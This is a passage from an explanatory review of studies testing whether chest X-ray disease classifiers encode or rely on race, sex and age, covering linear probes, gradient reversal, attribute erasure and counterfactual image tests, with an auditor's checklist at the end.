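Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, asked whether disease classifiers use race or sex. They worked with two large public datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Their transfer test is in effect a linear probe for race on the last hidden layer. They ran it on four encoders, with these AUROCs on CheXpert:

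| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe could predict race as well from an encoder never trained on X-rays as from one trained to diagnose disease. The probe result is therefore not evidence that disease training taught the network to recognise race.

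Glocker and colleagues call a successful probe a necessary but not sufficient condition for a model to use an attribute, because two tasks can weight the same features differently, as the readouts of the two toy networks do. "Necessary" is slightly too strong, because a model can use an attribute that a linear probe can't decode, as in the earlier example of a layer holding only a product.

The team next checked whether the classifiers' errors differed by race for reasons unrelated to the model. In CheXpert, Black patients are younger on average and have different rates of disease, so the team resampled the test set to match the groups on both. Before resampling, with one threshold for everyone, the classifier gave the label "no finding" to 23% of the Black patients who should not have had it, compared with 20% of such White patients. After resampling, both figures were 20%.

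The gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The classifier detected 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% afterwards. Age and prevalence therefore don't explain this gap. The classifier's use of race could explain it, but so could errors in the diagnostic labels or the smaller number of Black patients in the training data.

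The team also examined the 1,024 features in the last hidden layer by plotting the first four principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Disease separated clearly along the first component, while race and sex showed no obvious pattern. In a second network, trained to predict race and sex as well as disease, sex dominated the first component, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. This network detected disease about as well as the ordinary one, so the stronger encoding of race and sex did not improve diagnosis.

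The plots are weak evidence that the ordinary classifier ignores race, because they leave out directions with little variance, and a readout can put a large weight on such a direction. The effusion scores of Black patients were also distributed differently from those of White and Asian patients, which gives some reason to doubt that the classifier ignores race. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the classifiers used race, but warned that their plots could miss weak associations.

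### Training with the encoding turned up or down

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues varied how strongly the network encoded age. Their encoder fed two output layers, one for disease and one for age, and they multiplied the age layer's gradient by a factor before it reached the encoder. A positive factor makes age easier to read, zero gives an ordinary disease classifier, and a negative factor is gradient reversal. They trained 125 models, using 25 factors with five random seeds each.

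For each model, the researchers measured how accurately a new linear probe could predict age and how much the disease classifier's error rates varied with age. If the classifiers rely on age, their error rates should vary more with age in models that encode it more strongly. The toy networks show why if we replace s with γs in both hidden units, so that γ sets the strength of the encoding. The readout h₁ − h₂ outputs a for every γ, but the readout h₁ outputs a + γs, so its gap between the two groups is 2γ.

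The next table gives the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness. A positive value means that they rose together. The balanced and biased datasets are subsets of the original one. Patients with effusion were on average 3.1 years older than those without it in the original data, and 11.2 years older in the biased data.

| Condition and attribute | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, balanced data | −0.12 | 0.22 |
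| Effusion and age, original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne and age, in skin images | 0.18 | 0.075 |

Encoding strength alone was a poor predictor of unfairness. Among models whose age probe was off by 8.5 to 9.5 years on average, error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, but by 47% per decade after training on biased data.

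Brown and colleagues have thin evidence for treating acne as a case where a model is unfair for some reason other than a shortcut. The correlation of 0.18 for acne is close to the 0.22 that they count as a shortcut for effusion. Each figure comes from little more than 100 models, so chance could easily explain the difference.

This method has an advantage over editing a finished model because it trains the readout together with the encoder. The readout never receives activations unlike those it was trained on, so damage from an artificial edit can't explain the result. The method also measures unfairness directly, which matters more to patients than a shift in an internal score.

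However, the 125 models are different networks, so the correlation is evidence about the training method, not about the particular model a hospital might install. Gradient reversal can also remove features that indicate both age and disease. On the original data, models that encoded less age information were slightly fairer but also less accurate, and the test can't separate the effect of losing age information from that of losing disease information. Because the probe was linear, age information could also have remained in a nonlinear form. Brown and colleagues say their method detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its size.

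### Fairness in one hospital and in others

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, using combinations of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes and six training methods. On test data from the same hospital, models that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger gaps in error rates between groups. They report correlations for five combinations of task and attribute, ranging from 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung to 0.82 for age and "no finding".

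They conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, although they acknowledge that a model can encode an attribute without using it. Their correlations are weaker evidence than Brown and colleagues' experiment, because training settings such as the learning rate also varied and could affect both encoding and fairness. The two studies are still compatible. Stronger encoding can go with greater unfairness when the task and data stay the same, and the same strength of encoding can have very different consequences when attribute and disease are more closely linked.

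Fairness often did not carry over to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on outside data. One model trained on CheXpert had almost no gap between women and men in its rate of false "no finding" labels on CheXpert, but a gap of 3.2 percentage points on MIMIC-CXR. The error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

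Over 42 tests on outside data, choosing the model whose features encoded the least about the attribute gave smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Gradient reversal was also the fairest of the six training methods on outside data. A probe can help developers choose among models even if it can't show whether any one of them uses the attribute.

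Developers still aim to reduce how much their models encode demographic attributes. Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, report cutting a measure of demographic structure in disease features by 59% with a slight loss of diagnostic accuracy. An auditor can't tell from that figure how much the model's use of the attributes fell.

### Removing the attribute in studies from 2026

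These attributes are also easy to decode from newer general-purpose encoders. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that a linear probe on one such encoder predicted sex, age and race from X-rays better than experienced radiologists could.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared how readable a patient attribute was in six frozen encoders with how much removing it affected disease classification. They subtracted from each activation the part that a linear regression could predict from the attribute, trained a new disease classifier on what remained, and measured the loss in AUROC over ten findings.

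| Attribute | Probe AUROC | Loss in disease AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of these attributes to decode, and removing it reduced performance the least. But the new classifier could learn to work without that information, so the small loss doesn't show that the original classifier ignored it. The chest-drain experiment showed that readouts on the same frozen X-ray encoder can differ greatly in how much they rely on a shortcut.

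The best predictor of the loss was how strongly the attribute was associated with the finding in the data, which explained about half the variation. Erasing an attribute that is correlated with the label also removes part of the disease signal, which may account for some of this relationship. Kim and colleagues therefore do not treat the loss as proof that the model causally relies on the attribute.

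Kim and colleagues also found an average AUROC gap of 0.069 between the best and worst of four racial groups, and removing race barely changed it. This suggests that the gap has other causes, but AUROC within a group depends only on how the model ranks that group's members. If a model added the same amount to every Black patient's score, AUROC among Black patients would stay the same while their error rates at a fixed threshold changed. The test could therefore miss one of the simplest ways of using race.

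Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured error rates at a fixed threshold and found larger effects. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from two encoders and trained new classifiers with one hidden layer. The difference in underdiagnosis between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one encoder, and from 13.6 to 10.1 with the other. The results for race were inconclusive.

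The age result suggests that readable age information contributed to the gap. However, erasing age may also have removed signs of disease, since diagnostic AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. The erasure was also incomplete. A nonlinear probe on one encoder still detected sex with an AUROC of 0.994.

Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, came closer to changing the attribute alone. They left the classifier as it was and used an image generator to produce 16 versions of each X-ray, covering two sexes and eight ages. They counted how often the diagnosis of effusion changed. They also built classifiers with known biases, for example by adding a fixed amount to every woman's score. Adding 1 barely changed the ordinary test loss (0.444 to 0.443) but raised the average loss over the generated images from 0.594 to 0.771.

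In a test on data from a second hospital, an ordinary classifier gave 14.3% of the generated versions a different decision from the original X-ray. The figure rose only to 15.8% for the classifier with the strongest trained sex bias and 17.4% for the one with the strongest age bias. The high starting point could mean that the ordinary classifier responds to sex and age, or that the generator changes other things too. The generator also treats lung size as a separate cause of the image and holds it fixed, although sex affects lung size.

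### What an auditor could conclude

Suppose an auditor has to judge whether one particular classifier uses race. The evidence would support these conclusions:

| Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A network trained on race labels predicts race | The images reveal race or something that varies with it |
| A probe reads race from the disease classifier | The readout could use that information |
| An error gap remains in matched groups | Something other than the matched factors causes the gap |
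| Unfairness follows encoding across retrained models | This way of training tends to produce reliance on race or on features removed with it |
| Removing race before retraining narrows the gap | The removed information contributed to unfairness in classifiers trained this way |
| Changing race in the image changes the diagnosis | The classifier responds to something the generator changed |

None of these studies edited the hidden activations of a finished disease classifier while keeping its readout fixed. An auditor could start with a simple version of that test. In Glocker and colleagues' classifier, the score for effusion before the final sigmoid is a weighted sum of the 1,024 features, with weights w. Let d be the difference in mean activations between Black and White patients with the same effusion label and similar ages. If w·d is zero for each label, the mean difference between the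 groups at that layer does not affect the effusion score.

A non-zero result is harder to interpret because one group may have more fluid on average, and d would then include severity as well as race. The auditor would need to match patients on the amount of fluid before calculating d. They could then swap the component along d between matched patients, using the controls described earlier, including a copy of the classifier with a known dependence on race.
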